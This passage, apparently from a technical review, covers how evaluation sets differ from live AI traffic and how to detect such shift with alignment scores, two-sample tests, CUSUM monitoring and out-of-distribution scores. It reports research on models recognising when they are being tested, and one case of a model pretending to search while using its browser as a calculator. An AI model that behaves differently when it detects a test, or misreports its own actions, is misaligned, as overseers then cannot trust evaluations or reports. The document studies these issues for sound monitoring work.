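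Levit and colleagues applied this to requests for Excel documents, using one week of traffic from April 2026 as the production side. An existing test set, which staff assembled by hand over the product's lifetime, scored 0.284. They then sampled about 1,000 new descriptions from the production statistics in each of two ways. The set sampled by picking each dimension's value independently scored 0.897, and the set that preserved dependencies between pairs of dimensions scored 0.917. A language model can turn such descriptions into written requests, and the product did worse on the resulting aligned test set. Another language model, acting as judge, rated its accuracy 3.71 out of 5, down from 4.29 on the old set, and its reliability 3.44, down from 3.85.

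### How much the alignment score shows

The score of 0.284 is good evidence that the old test set differed from real use. The score of 0.917 is much weaker evidence that the new set resembles real use. The researchers sampled the new set from the same distributions that the score measures, so a high score mostly confirms that the sampler worked.

Another limitation is that a test set can score well even when it combines dimensions unrealistically. The simple sampler chooses each dimension independently, which produces combinations that no real user would ask for, such as the paper's example of a legal document in a casual tone. Its set still scored 0.897, almost as high as the set that preserved the dependencies between dimensions. Levit and colleagues credit the small difference to the better combinations, but this is hard to reconcile with their formulas, in which each dimension's alignment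 depends only on that dimension's own distribution. With about 1,000 descriptions per set, chance could explain some of the gap. Either way, a test set with the right shares of Portuguese and chemistry could score well without a single Portuguese question about chemicals.

ProxyDrift also cannot detect a use that its dimensions do not describe. Its list of languages includes Portuguese, but its 21 subject areas do not include farming, and no dimension records whether a wrong answer could injure someone. Pesticide questions might end up under natural sciences, the environment or "other". The system does not yet describe the contents of attached documents either, and the researchers leave that to future work.

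Small groups barely affect the score even when a dimension describes them. If Portuguese made up 1 in 100,000 requests in the two-language example, the alignment would be about 0.996. The score also depends on the number of categories. ProxyDrift's language list has eleven values. If the other nine were unused on both sides but still included in the shuffle, most shuffles would leave no overlap, and the average distance would rise to 0.918. The alignment for the original example, with 10 per cent of requests in Portuguese, would rise from 0.585 to 0.752, or from "average" to "good", with the same requests.

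The symmetry of the distance is a bigger problem for safety. If P and O are swapped, so that testers tried Portuguese in 10 per cent of prompts and no user writes it, the distance is still 0.228. That gap only wastes some testing time, whereas the original gap leaves a tenth of users without test evidence. A developer who uses this measure should therefore check which categories appear in live traffic but not in the tests.

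The fall in accuracy also has more than one possible explanation. Levit and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that the old test set inflated the product's scores. But a language model generated the new requests, and they may be harder than real ones in some way that the 21 dimensions do not record. Without guidance, a separate language model could not reliably tell 100 synthetic requests from 100 human ones. When the researchers told it what to look for, it was right 65 per cent of the time, mainly because it recognised human requests by features such as typing errors and unstated context. Scoring the product on real requests that staff have permission to read would help to distinguish between these explanations.

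### Whether models can tell tests from real use

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, offers broader evidence that test inputs differ from real ones, because a model can tell two sets of conversations apart only if they differ. Needham and co-authors made the first systematic measurement in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, which means it had an 83% chance of giving a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. For transcripts of agents at work, the AUROC was as high as 0.95.

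Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tests and models. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 transcripts, and within each of the three closed-source families the newest model scored highest. However, a transcript contains a model's replies as well as the user's prompts, and which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores on real transcripts. Every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. These studies therefore partly measure the style of the replies rather than a difference in inputs.

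Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) by using GPT-5.2 to generate the replies in every condition. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conversations from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a particular name. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

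Format may explain much of the gap. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. She then rewrote real users' prompts in benchmark style, such as multiple-choice questions, and the classifier labelled 94.5 per cent of them as evaluations. It labelled none of the conversational test prompts that way. After she trained it on examples that mixed format and purpose, the error on rewritten prompts dropped to 7.2 per cent. The study covers one fairly small model, but it suggests that a monitor with benchmark questions as its reference could respond mostly to layout, so that live traffic would look very different from the tests even if the subjects were identical.

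One remedy is to rewrite test prompts in the style of real requests before comparing them with live traffic. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends such rewriting for safety evaluations generally. Some differences will remain. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of its staff's coding work with Claude to separate differences due to the task from differences due to the environment. The institute can make a test environment more realistic, but many of the risks it tests for occur only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models, so a test set that includes those tasks ought to differ from today's traffic.

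Developers have started to publish such comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the developer's model states that it is in a test when given safety evaluations and when given deployment prompts. Apart from tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, the two rates were consistent. This is only weak evidence that the inputs are alike, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

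### Building evaluations from production traffic

A more direct way to close the gap is to build the tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then estimate how often the new model misbehaves, and after release the researchers compare the estimates with how often it actually misbehaved. They did this for several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations.

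The test on GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One comparison used only the categories covered by both the simulation and OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts. Where the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts. But over all 20 categories, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was a factor of 21. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

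Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what people asked from one model to the next therefore mattered less. This supports using the previous model's traffic to test its successor in the same product. The researchers do not claim that this would hold if a new model gained substantially different abilities or tools.

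The age and source of the conversations still affected the error, which averaged 2.44-fold with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 1.75-fold with recent production traffic. Outside auditors who cannot get a company's logs can use WildChat as a substitute. Williams and colleagues suspect that they should have sampled only the most recent traffic, because rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system's instructions may account for some of this variation.

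Old traffic contains only what people asked of the old product. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a replay of past work leaves out requests that users never submitted because the system was slow, and difficult ones that operators sent elsewhere. OpenAI's sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and all API traffic. The farm workers reach the invented assistant through an API, so a simulation with the same exclusions would contain none of their questions. Including their questions might not be enough either, because the researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent of traffic, three times the farm workers' share.

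## Testing whether two batches of inputs differ

A developer with a reference sample can use a two-sample test to judge whether live traffic comes from the same distribution. The usual tests can detect a large change with a few hundred or a few thousand inputs. They are much worse at finding new uses that make up a small share of traffic, because halving that share roughly quadruples the number of inputs needed.

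### From conversations to a p-value

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shift in images, and most later work follows a similar procedure. The developer first represents each input numerically, either by labels such as language or topic or by an embedding, which is a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. An embedding may have hundreds of dimensions, and some tests lose power as dimensions are added, so the developer next reduces the number of dimensions. The developer then runs one or more tests, corrects for the number run, and compares the result with a threshold that sets the false alarm rate.

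A test usually produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both batches came from the same distribution. If the alarm goes off whenever the p-value is below 0.05, a correctly calibrated test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when the distribution hasn't changed.

For a single continuous quantity, such as message length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

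Z = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|.

If 60 per cent of reference messages but only 45 per cent of live messages have fewer than 50 words, Z is at least 0.15.

For categories, the chi-square test compares each observed count O with the count E that would be expected if the batches had the same mix:

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E.

Suppose spreadsheet questions make up 100 of 1,000 reference conversations and 150 of 1,000 live ones. The expected counts in each batch are 125 spreadsheet questions and 875 other conversations. X² is then 2 × 25²/125 + 2 × 25²/875, or about 11.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.0007.

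A developer that tests many quantities will get false alarms more often. If it tested each of the 21 dimensions that Levit and colleagues use at the 0.05 level, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 66 per cent (1 − 0.95^21). The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a p-value would have to be below 0.0024 to raise an alarm. The spreadsheet result would still be significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) applies it to 50 features at once.

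The same paper compares calibrated thresholds with rules of thumb for the population stability index (PSI), a popular drift score:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

When two batches come from the same distribution, the population stability index (PSI) multiplied by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the batch sizes, approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The PSI values expected by chance therefore depend on batch size, but a common rule treats any PSI above 0.1 as a change worth attention. With five categories and 100 inputs in each batch, PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance about 29 per cent of the time. With 3,000 inputs in each batch, a test at the 0.05 level would flag a change once PSI exceeded about 0.006, so the common rule would miss many real changes. Calibrating the threshold takes almost no effort, and I see no good reason to use a fixed one.

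### Maximum mean discrepancy

The KS test handles one number at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings, using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Rabanser and colleagues use

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones. They set σ to the median distance between inputs.

MMD checks whether inputs resemble others in their own batch more than they resemble inputs in the other batch. If x and x′ come from the reference distribution P, and y and y′ from the live distribution Q, then

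MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

When P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. With m reference inputs and n live ones, the estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

1/(m(m − 1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of an input with itself.

An equivalent definition makes the later arithmetic easier. A kernel implicitly places every input at a point in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. If μ_P and μ_Q are the average positions of the two distributions, MMD² is the squared distance between them, ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖².

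To get a p-value, the developer pools the batches, randomly splits the pool into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates the statistic, and repeats the split many times. The p-value is the share of splits in which the statistic is at least as large as it was for the original batches. This permutation test assumes that the inputs are independent. If one customer's software sends a thousand nearly identical requests, shuffling them individually counts them as a thousand separate pieces of evidence, so the developer should shuffle whole accounts instead.

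The computation MMD requires grows with the square of the sample size because it compares every pair. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) propose a test that needs less computation. It counts how many of the nearest neighbours of reference inputs also come from the reference sample. Under their null hypothesis, with n₁ reference inputs among n in total and k neighbours each, the expected count is k × n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1). A higher count indicates that the batches differ. When they timed both tests on a graphics processor, MMD ran out of memory at smaller sample sizes than the nearest-neighbour test. They applied their test to detecting machine-written text and unsupported answers, so its value for monitoring user traffic is untested.

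### The classifier two-sample test

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell reference inputs from live ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out five steps:

1. Label reference inputs 0 and live inputs 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
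4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing. A classifier's accuracy on N held-out inputs is then approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4N). For 2,000 held-out inputs, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, so a test at the 0.05 level raises an alarm when accuracy exceeds 51.8 per cent.

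When the distributions differ, let the classifier's expected accuracy be 1/2 + ε. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the chance of detecting the change, called the test's power, is approximately

Φ[(ε√N − z/2)/√(1/4 − ε²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 0.05 false alarm rate. More flexible classifiers may increase ε, but they need more training data, which leaves fewer inputs for N. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) counts this loss as a weakness of the method for small samples, along with low power because accuracy can take only a limited number of values.

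In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared research papers from different areas of machine learning. With 216 papers for testing, their neural network distinguished Bayesian papers from deep learning papers in every run. MMD did so in 91 per cent of runs, but a faster version that uses only some of the pairs did so in only 26 per cent. When both batches contained Bayesian papers, the neural network gave a false alarm in 0.2 per cent of runs.

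A classifier's main practical advantage over MMD, which by itself gives only a number, is that it helps explain an alarm. The developer can read the live inputs that the classifier most confidently identified as live, and if many are in Portuguese, the cause is obvious. But the classifier will use any difference it can find, including the layout of benchmark questions.

### Tests on images and text

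Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects). They rotated images, added noise, removed examples of one class and made small adversarial changes meant to fool a classifier. Each change affected 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the relevant images, and the tests received between 10 and 10,000 images. The researchers repeated each experiment on five random splits at a significance level of 0.05.

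The best representation was the set of probabilities that an image classifier, trained for its ordinary task, assigned to the ten classes. Running a KS test on each class's probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction, detected 47 per cent of the simulated shifts from 100 images, 70 per cent from 1,000 and 79 per cent from 10,000. The researchers were surprised that these separate tests did about as well as MMD. The classifier two-sample test did badly with 100 images or fewer but improved with more.

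Shifts that affected only a small share of images were much harder to detect. When 10 per cent of images had changed, the best combination of methods detected 54 per cent of shifts from 1,000 images and 66 per cent from 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that methods for finding individual outliers might suit this case better. They left language data for future work.

Later comparisons on text are smaller and less systematic. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (Sodar and Sekseria, 2023) used 15,000 news articles with no sports stories as a reference and tested batches of 5,000 articles, with the share about sport ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. When 10 per cent of the articles in a batch were about sport, MMD gave average p-values of 0.01 or less with each of three ways of representing the articles.

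However, the same tests also gave suspiciously low p-values when nothing had changed. With no sports stories in the test batches, MMD's average p-value was 0.00 using a representation based on word frequencies and 0.07 using another, Doc2Vec. A calibrated test should average about 0.5, and chance is unlikely to explain 0.07, even with only five test batches. The problem may arise because Sodar and Sekseria fitted these representations to the same articles they used as the reference. A representation can fit the texts it was fitted to differently from new texts, even when both come from the same source. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by learning the representation from one set of images and testing on two others. A developer should do the same, and should also run the complete procedure on two random halves of its reference sample to check the false alarm rate.

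The choice of embedding also affects how well a test detects changes. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) grouped reference texts into clusters, measured how the share of texts in each cluster changed, and compared six ways of representing text. Most of the team worked for Fiddler AI, which sells a monitoring product that uses the method. Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embeddings worked well, Word2Vec was consistently poor, and BERT and a word-frequency method gave mixed results. Using more than six to ten clusters helped little, but the shifts tested were changes in the shares of broad categories such as science and religion. With only ten large clusters, a rare question about pesticides would be grouped into whichever was nearest.

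The sample size needed also depends on what kind of change matters. *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings* (2023) suggests that 500 texts from each collection are enough for its test, which it uses to compare human-written datasets with synthetic ones. But if only 1 per cent of live traffic were new, a sample of 500 would contain about five new texts.

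### Why small new uses are hard to detect

Suppose a share e of live traffic is a new use with distribution R, and the rest still follows the reference distribution P. Then

Q = (1 − e)P + eR.

Average positions combine in the same proportions, so μ_Q = (1 − e)μ_P + eμ_R. Subtracting μ_P gives

μ_Q − μ_P = e(μ_R − μ_P),

and therefore

MMD²(P, Q) = e² MMD²(P, R).

If the new use makes up 1 per cent of traffic, MMD² is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all the traffic were new. At 0.1 per cent, it is one millionth.

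The other half of the argument concerns chance. With n inputs in each batch, the estimate of MMD² can be written as the average over pairs i ≠ j of

Hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ).

If nothing has changed, the variance of this average is 2E[H²]/(n(n − 1)), so its typical random error is proportional to 1/n. The test can detect the new use only when e² MMD²(P, R) is large compared with a constant divided by n, so the required n is proportional to 1/e².

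To work out the constants in an artificial example, suppose reference traffic has ten equally common topics, and the kernel is 1 when two conversations share a topic and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences in topic shares. Between the reference and a batch entirely about an eleventh topic, it would be 10 × 0.1² + 1², or 1.1. For an 80 per cent chance of detection at a 0.05 false alarm rate, the test needs about 2.1/e² conversations in each batch.

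The classifier test gives a similar answer. Even if the new use looks nothing like the old uses, the best possible classifier is right only 1/2 + e/2 of the time, because the other live inputs look exactly like reference inputs. With ε = e/2, the formula from Lopez-Paz and Oquab implies that the test needs about 6.2/e² held-out inputs, half of them live, for the same chance of detection.

| New share of traffic | MMD² | Conversations per batch for MMD | Time to collect live batch at 1 million a day | Held-out inputs for classifier |
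|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00011 | 21,000 | 30 minutes | 62,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0000011 | 2.1 million | 2 days | 6.2 million |
| 0.001% | 0.00000000011 | 21 billion | 57 years | 62 billion |

The last row shows the farm workers' share when they first appear. At that share, collecting enough conversations would take 57 years. Their share and the rest of the traffic would change long before then, so the test would be useless for finding them. At 0.1 per cent, a developer with this much traffic could collect enough conversations, but MMD would have to compare 4.4 trillion pairs between the two batches, in addition to the pairs within each batch.

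The example is also optimistic, because its kernel separates the new topic perfectly. If the new use resembles old ones, MMD²(P, R) is smaller and the test needs a correspondingly larger sample. This helps explain why Rabanser and colleagues' tests often missed changes to 10 per cent of images, since some of the changes were slight. A better kernel can help, and *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2024) trains one to make MMD² large relative to its random variation. For any fixed kernel, though, the required sample grows as 1/e².

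The tests check for a difference anywhere in the distribution, so random variation in the ten old topics hides the new eleventh topic. About 210 of 21,000 live conversations would concern the new topic, and someone who already knew to count them would find it easily.

### Testing every day

Each time a monitor repeats its test, there is another chance of a false alarm. At the 0.05 level, a daily test would give about 18 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one within 30 days would be 79 per cent if the days were independent. Raising the alarm threshold solves this problem but makes the monitor slower to detect real changes.

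Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes monitoring with a running statistic W_t and a threshold b. The alarm goes off at

τ = the first time t at which W_t > b.

The developer chooses b to limit false alarms, and tries to keep the detection delay, the time between the start of a change and the alarm, as short as possible. Xie traces this approach to work by Page in 1954. Page's method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up small departures from normal that would not be alarming on their own. To detect an increase, it can use

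W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + z_t − κ),

where z_t is the day's departure from its usual value in standard deviations and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that delays a later alarm.

Suppose the developer classifies 1,000 random conversations a day and normally finds 100 about spreadsheets, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If κ is 0.5, a day with 110 adds about 0.55 to the sum. A second day with 113 adds 0.87, and a third with 95 subtracts 1.03. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 5.

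With this threshold, false alarms occur about every 930 days on average (by a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed scores). If the true share of spreadsheet questions rises from 10 to 10.95 per cent, a change of one standard deviation, the average detection delay is about 10 days. Checking each day separately against a limit of three standard deviations would increase the delay to 44 days, with false alarms about every 740 days. Lowering the CUSUM threshold to 4 would cut the delay to about 8 days, but false alarms would occur about every 340 days. The higher threshold seems better unless the extra two days matter a great deal.

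CUSUM is slow to detect very small changes. If the rise were a tenth of a standard deviation, from 10 to about 10.1 per cent, the average delay would be more than a year. The developer could shorten it by using a smaller allowance and a higher threshold, or by classifying more conversations each day.

Another approach is to compare new data with a fixed baseline repeatedly and combine the evidence. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this for a model's outputs. At regular intervals, it compares new replies with the baseline using a permutation test, then converts the p-values into e-values. When nothing has changed, an e-value averages at most 1, so the chance of a value of 20 or more is at most 5%. Some ways of combining e-values keep this guarantee however often someone checks. The same approach could work for inputs, but the developer would have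 to choose a combination rule that accounts for every comparison using the same baseline.

Xie points out a deeper problem with applying standard methods to language models. Users adapt to earlier replies and tools feed results back into later prompts, so successive interactions depend on one another. A threshold calculated for independent data may therefore produce far more false alarms than intended. The safest check is to run the monitor on past traffic from a period the developer has examined and count the alarms.

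### Weekends, school terms and product launches

Real traffic also changes for ordinary reasons. Leest and colleagues list events, trends and seasonality among the causes of shift. In the invented example, suppose spreadsheet questions make up 12 per cent of traffic on weekdays and 5 per cent at weekends, which averages 10 per cent. If the CUSUM monitor uses a baseline of 10 per cent every day, each weekday adds about 1.6 to the sum. The sum starts from zero on Monday, and the monitor raises an alarm every Thursday.

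Comparing Mondays with earlier Mondays would account for weekly patterns, but accounting for school terms requires a longer history. Homework questions may fall sharply during school holidays, whose dates differ between countries. Product launches follow no seasonal pattern, so the developer should record their dates and predict their effects beforehand. If the developer releases a spreadsheet feature on Tuesday, it should expect more spreadsheet questions on Wednesday, but the launch would not explain a rise in medical questions.

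Faults in data collection can look just like changes in use. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service whose records show a fall in listening. Users may be listening less, or the software may have failed to match some of them to their activity and recorded zeros. Similarly, if an assistant's logging system stops saving the text of attached files, the developer may think people have stopped uploading them. The developer should rule out such faults before looking for new users.

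Larger samples make tests more likely to flag harmless changes. In the earlier example, 2.1 million conversations in each batch were enough to detect a new use with a 0.1 per cent share. With that many, a chi-square test would also raise an alarm if spreadsheet questions went from 10 to 10.1 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues found a real case when their tests flagged a difference between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which people generally treat as random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. A KS test gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but their check on a classifier's accuracy indicated that the difference was harmless.

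The opposite danger is that a developer explains away a change that matters. Pesticide questions are seasonal because farmers spray at certain times of year, so a seasonal adjustment that includes them would treat them as normal the following spring. A known product launch can explain an alarm, but someone still needs to read a sample of the new conversations.

### How much real prompts change

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures change in real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its framework, LENS, uses the first prompt and reply from about 479,000 conversations classified as English and dated from April 2023 to May 2024.

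They built 192 settings, each with training prompts from one source and evaluation prompts from another. In 64 settings, the evaluation prompts came from a later period. Another 56 compared users grouped by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent a day. The other 72 compared nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

To measure similarity, they used MAUVE, a score developed for comparing machine-written and human text. It turns each prompt into an embedding, groups the embeddings into clusters and records the share of each batch in each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q. MAUVE then forms mixtures

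M_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

for values of λ between 0 and 1, and measures the divergences D(P‖M_λ) and D(Q‖M_λ). It converts each divergence D to exp(−cD), where c is a positive constant, so that zero divergence becomes 1. Plotting one converted value against the other as λ changes produces a curve, and the score is the area under it. A score near 1 means the batches are similar, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

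Seegmiller and Preum applied this to 1,000 prompts from each side. They also scored 72 pairs of random samples from the whole collection. This is useful because even batches from the same source won't score exactly 1. The table gives the average scores.

| What differed | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
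| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The gap between 0.96 and the other scores is good evidence that prompts differed by period, user group and place, but the reasons are less clear. The researchers read 90 pairs of prompts chosen to illustrate the shifts, and found that later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format, and that heavy users often repeated templates. Language may explain part of the very low score for places, because one of the paper's examples from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English. A few very active users could also have written a large share of the prompts from one place, although the paper doesn't test this.

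The last three columns come from a separate experiment with fine-tuned models, which are existing models given extra training. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of prompts and replies, producing 81 models. For each setting, they compared a model tuned on the original source with one tuned on data from the evaluation source. Both answered the same 100 evaluation prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better reply or declared a tie. This gave 57,600 comparisons across the three base models.

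The paper summarises the results as a "73% average loss", meaning that the model tuned on the original source lost 73 per cent of these head-to-head comparisons. This is not a drop in accuracy, and the judge did not assess safety. The losing reply might still have been acceptable. Two equally good models would each lose about half the comparisons that were not ties, so the result for time, 44 per cent lost against 37 per cent won, is only a modest disadvantage.

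The results for user groups and places are much more extreme, and I find them hard to interpret. User groups had the most similar prompts by MAUVE, yet their loss rate was twice that for time. The choice of opponent may be one reason. In the time settings, both models trained on early prompts and the opponent also trained on later ones, while in the other settings the two models trained on separate groups. Repeated prompts could also matter. The researchers removed exact duplicates and kept the evaluation prompts out of training, but slightly changed versions of a heavy user's template could still appear in both sets. In that case, the opponent would have trained on requests almost identical to those in the evaluation.

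In the time settings, both the shift and the loss rate tended to rise as the gap between training and evaluation grew. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) found a similar pattern in a classifier that recognises sentences about shopping, with a correlation of 0.77 between monthly MMD and the classifier's error measure. This is stronger than the weak relation Leest and colleagues describe, but it comes from one narrow task. The developer of a general assistant would still have to test its replies to find out whether a shift had made them less safe.

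## Flagging single inputs unlike those assessed

A two-sample test can show that traffic has changed, but not which conversations are responsible. To find them, a developer can score how unusual each input is and flag those that cross a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Much of the research concerns image classifiers and compares inputs with the classifiers' training data.

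### How the main scores work

Suppose a small classifier sorts the office assistant's prompts into three topics: spreadsheets, email and scheduling. For each topic k it computes a number f_k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_j).

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any topic. If it is low, no topic is a clear match, and the monitor uses this as a sign that the prompt is unfamiliar.

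This can fail badly. Say a spreadsheet question gets logits of 10, 7 and 6, and a pesticide question, which also contains quantities and units, gets 4, 1 and 0. Both have a maximum probability of 94 per cent, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score also uses their overall size:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x)).

The energy score is −10.07 for the spreadsheet question and −4.07 for the pesticide question, and a higher score counts as less familiar. The score separates the two prompts here only because the invented pesticide question got small logits, which the classifier's training does not guarantee.

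Mahalanobis distance uses the classifier's features, the list of numbers z that it computes just before the logits. The developer works out the average features μ_c for each topic and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features usually vary. The squared distance is

d² = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to a gap in a direction where inputs vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, a gap of 2 in the first adds 1 to d², while a gap of 1 in the second adds 100.

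To compute nearest-neighbour distance, the monitor embeds the new input and measures how far it is from the k-th closest input in the reference sample. This doesn't require a classifier. Using k greater than 1 prevents a single stray reference prompt from making a new use look familiar.

Another score is the input's likelihood under a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs. For text, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn, so longer texts tend to get lower likelihoods. Suppose a model trained on the assessed prompts gives the Portuguese reply "sim" a log-likelihood of −10 and an ordinary 15-word spreadsheet request −40. By likelihood alone, "sim" looks more normal. A likelihood ratio corrects for this by subtracting the log-likelihood under a second model, trained on broad text. If the second model gives −4 and −55,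 the differences are −6 and +15, and the spreadsheet request looks more normal.

### Setting a threshold and measuring the result

To set up a nearest-neighbour monitor, the developer might embed 10,000 assessed prompts as the reference sample and keep another 1,000 assessed prompts aside. It needs the second set because a prompt already in the reference sample has itself as its nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. With k = 3, it finds the distance from each of the 1,000 prompts to its third-closest reference prompt and sorts the results. If the 950th smallest is 0.38, a threshold of 0.38 flags 50 of the 1,000, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. (With 1,000 prompts, the true rate is probably between 3.7 and 6.5 per cent.)

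A Portuguese question about pesticides has its three closest reference prompts at distances of 0.41, 0.44 and 0.46. Its score is the largest of these, 0.46, so the monitor flags it. The monitor also flags an oddly worded spreadsheet question with a score of 0.40, which is a false alarm. At a million conversations a day, there would be about 50,000 such false alarms.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unusual than a random familiar one. They also report the false positive rate at 95 per cent detection, or FPR@95. Papers differ on which inputs count as positives, so FPR@95 has two meanings. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, and report the share of unfamiliar ones that it wrongly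 accepts. For the monitor above, this is the share of new uses it misses. Under the opposite convention, FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 misses 43 per cent of unfamiliar inputs at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. A developer should therefore look for the miss rate at the threshold it would use.

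### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihood

Likelihood can rank inputs the wrong way round, even though it seems the most principled of these scores because it estimates directly how common an input is. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* when they trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a likelier image, new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, or dimensions, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits, which makes the likelihood of the house numbers about 2^3300 times higher.

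Nalisnick and colleagues got the same result when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, and when they used two other kinds of generative model. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. They could explain the result for one restricted kind of model by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

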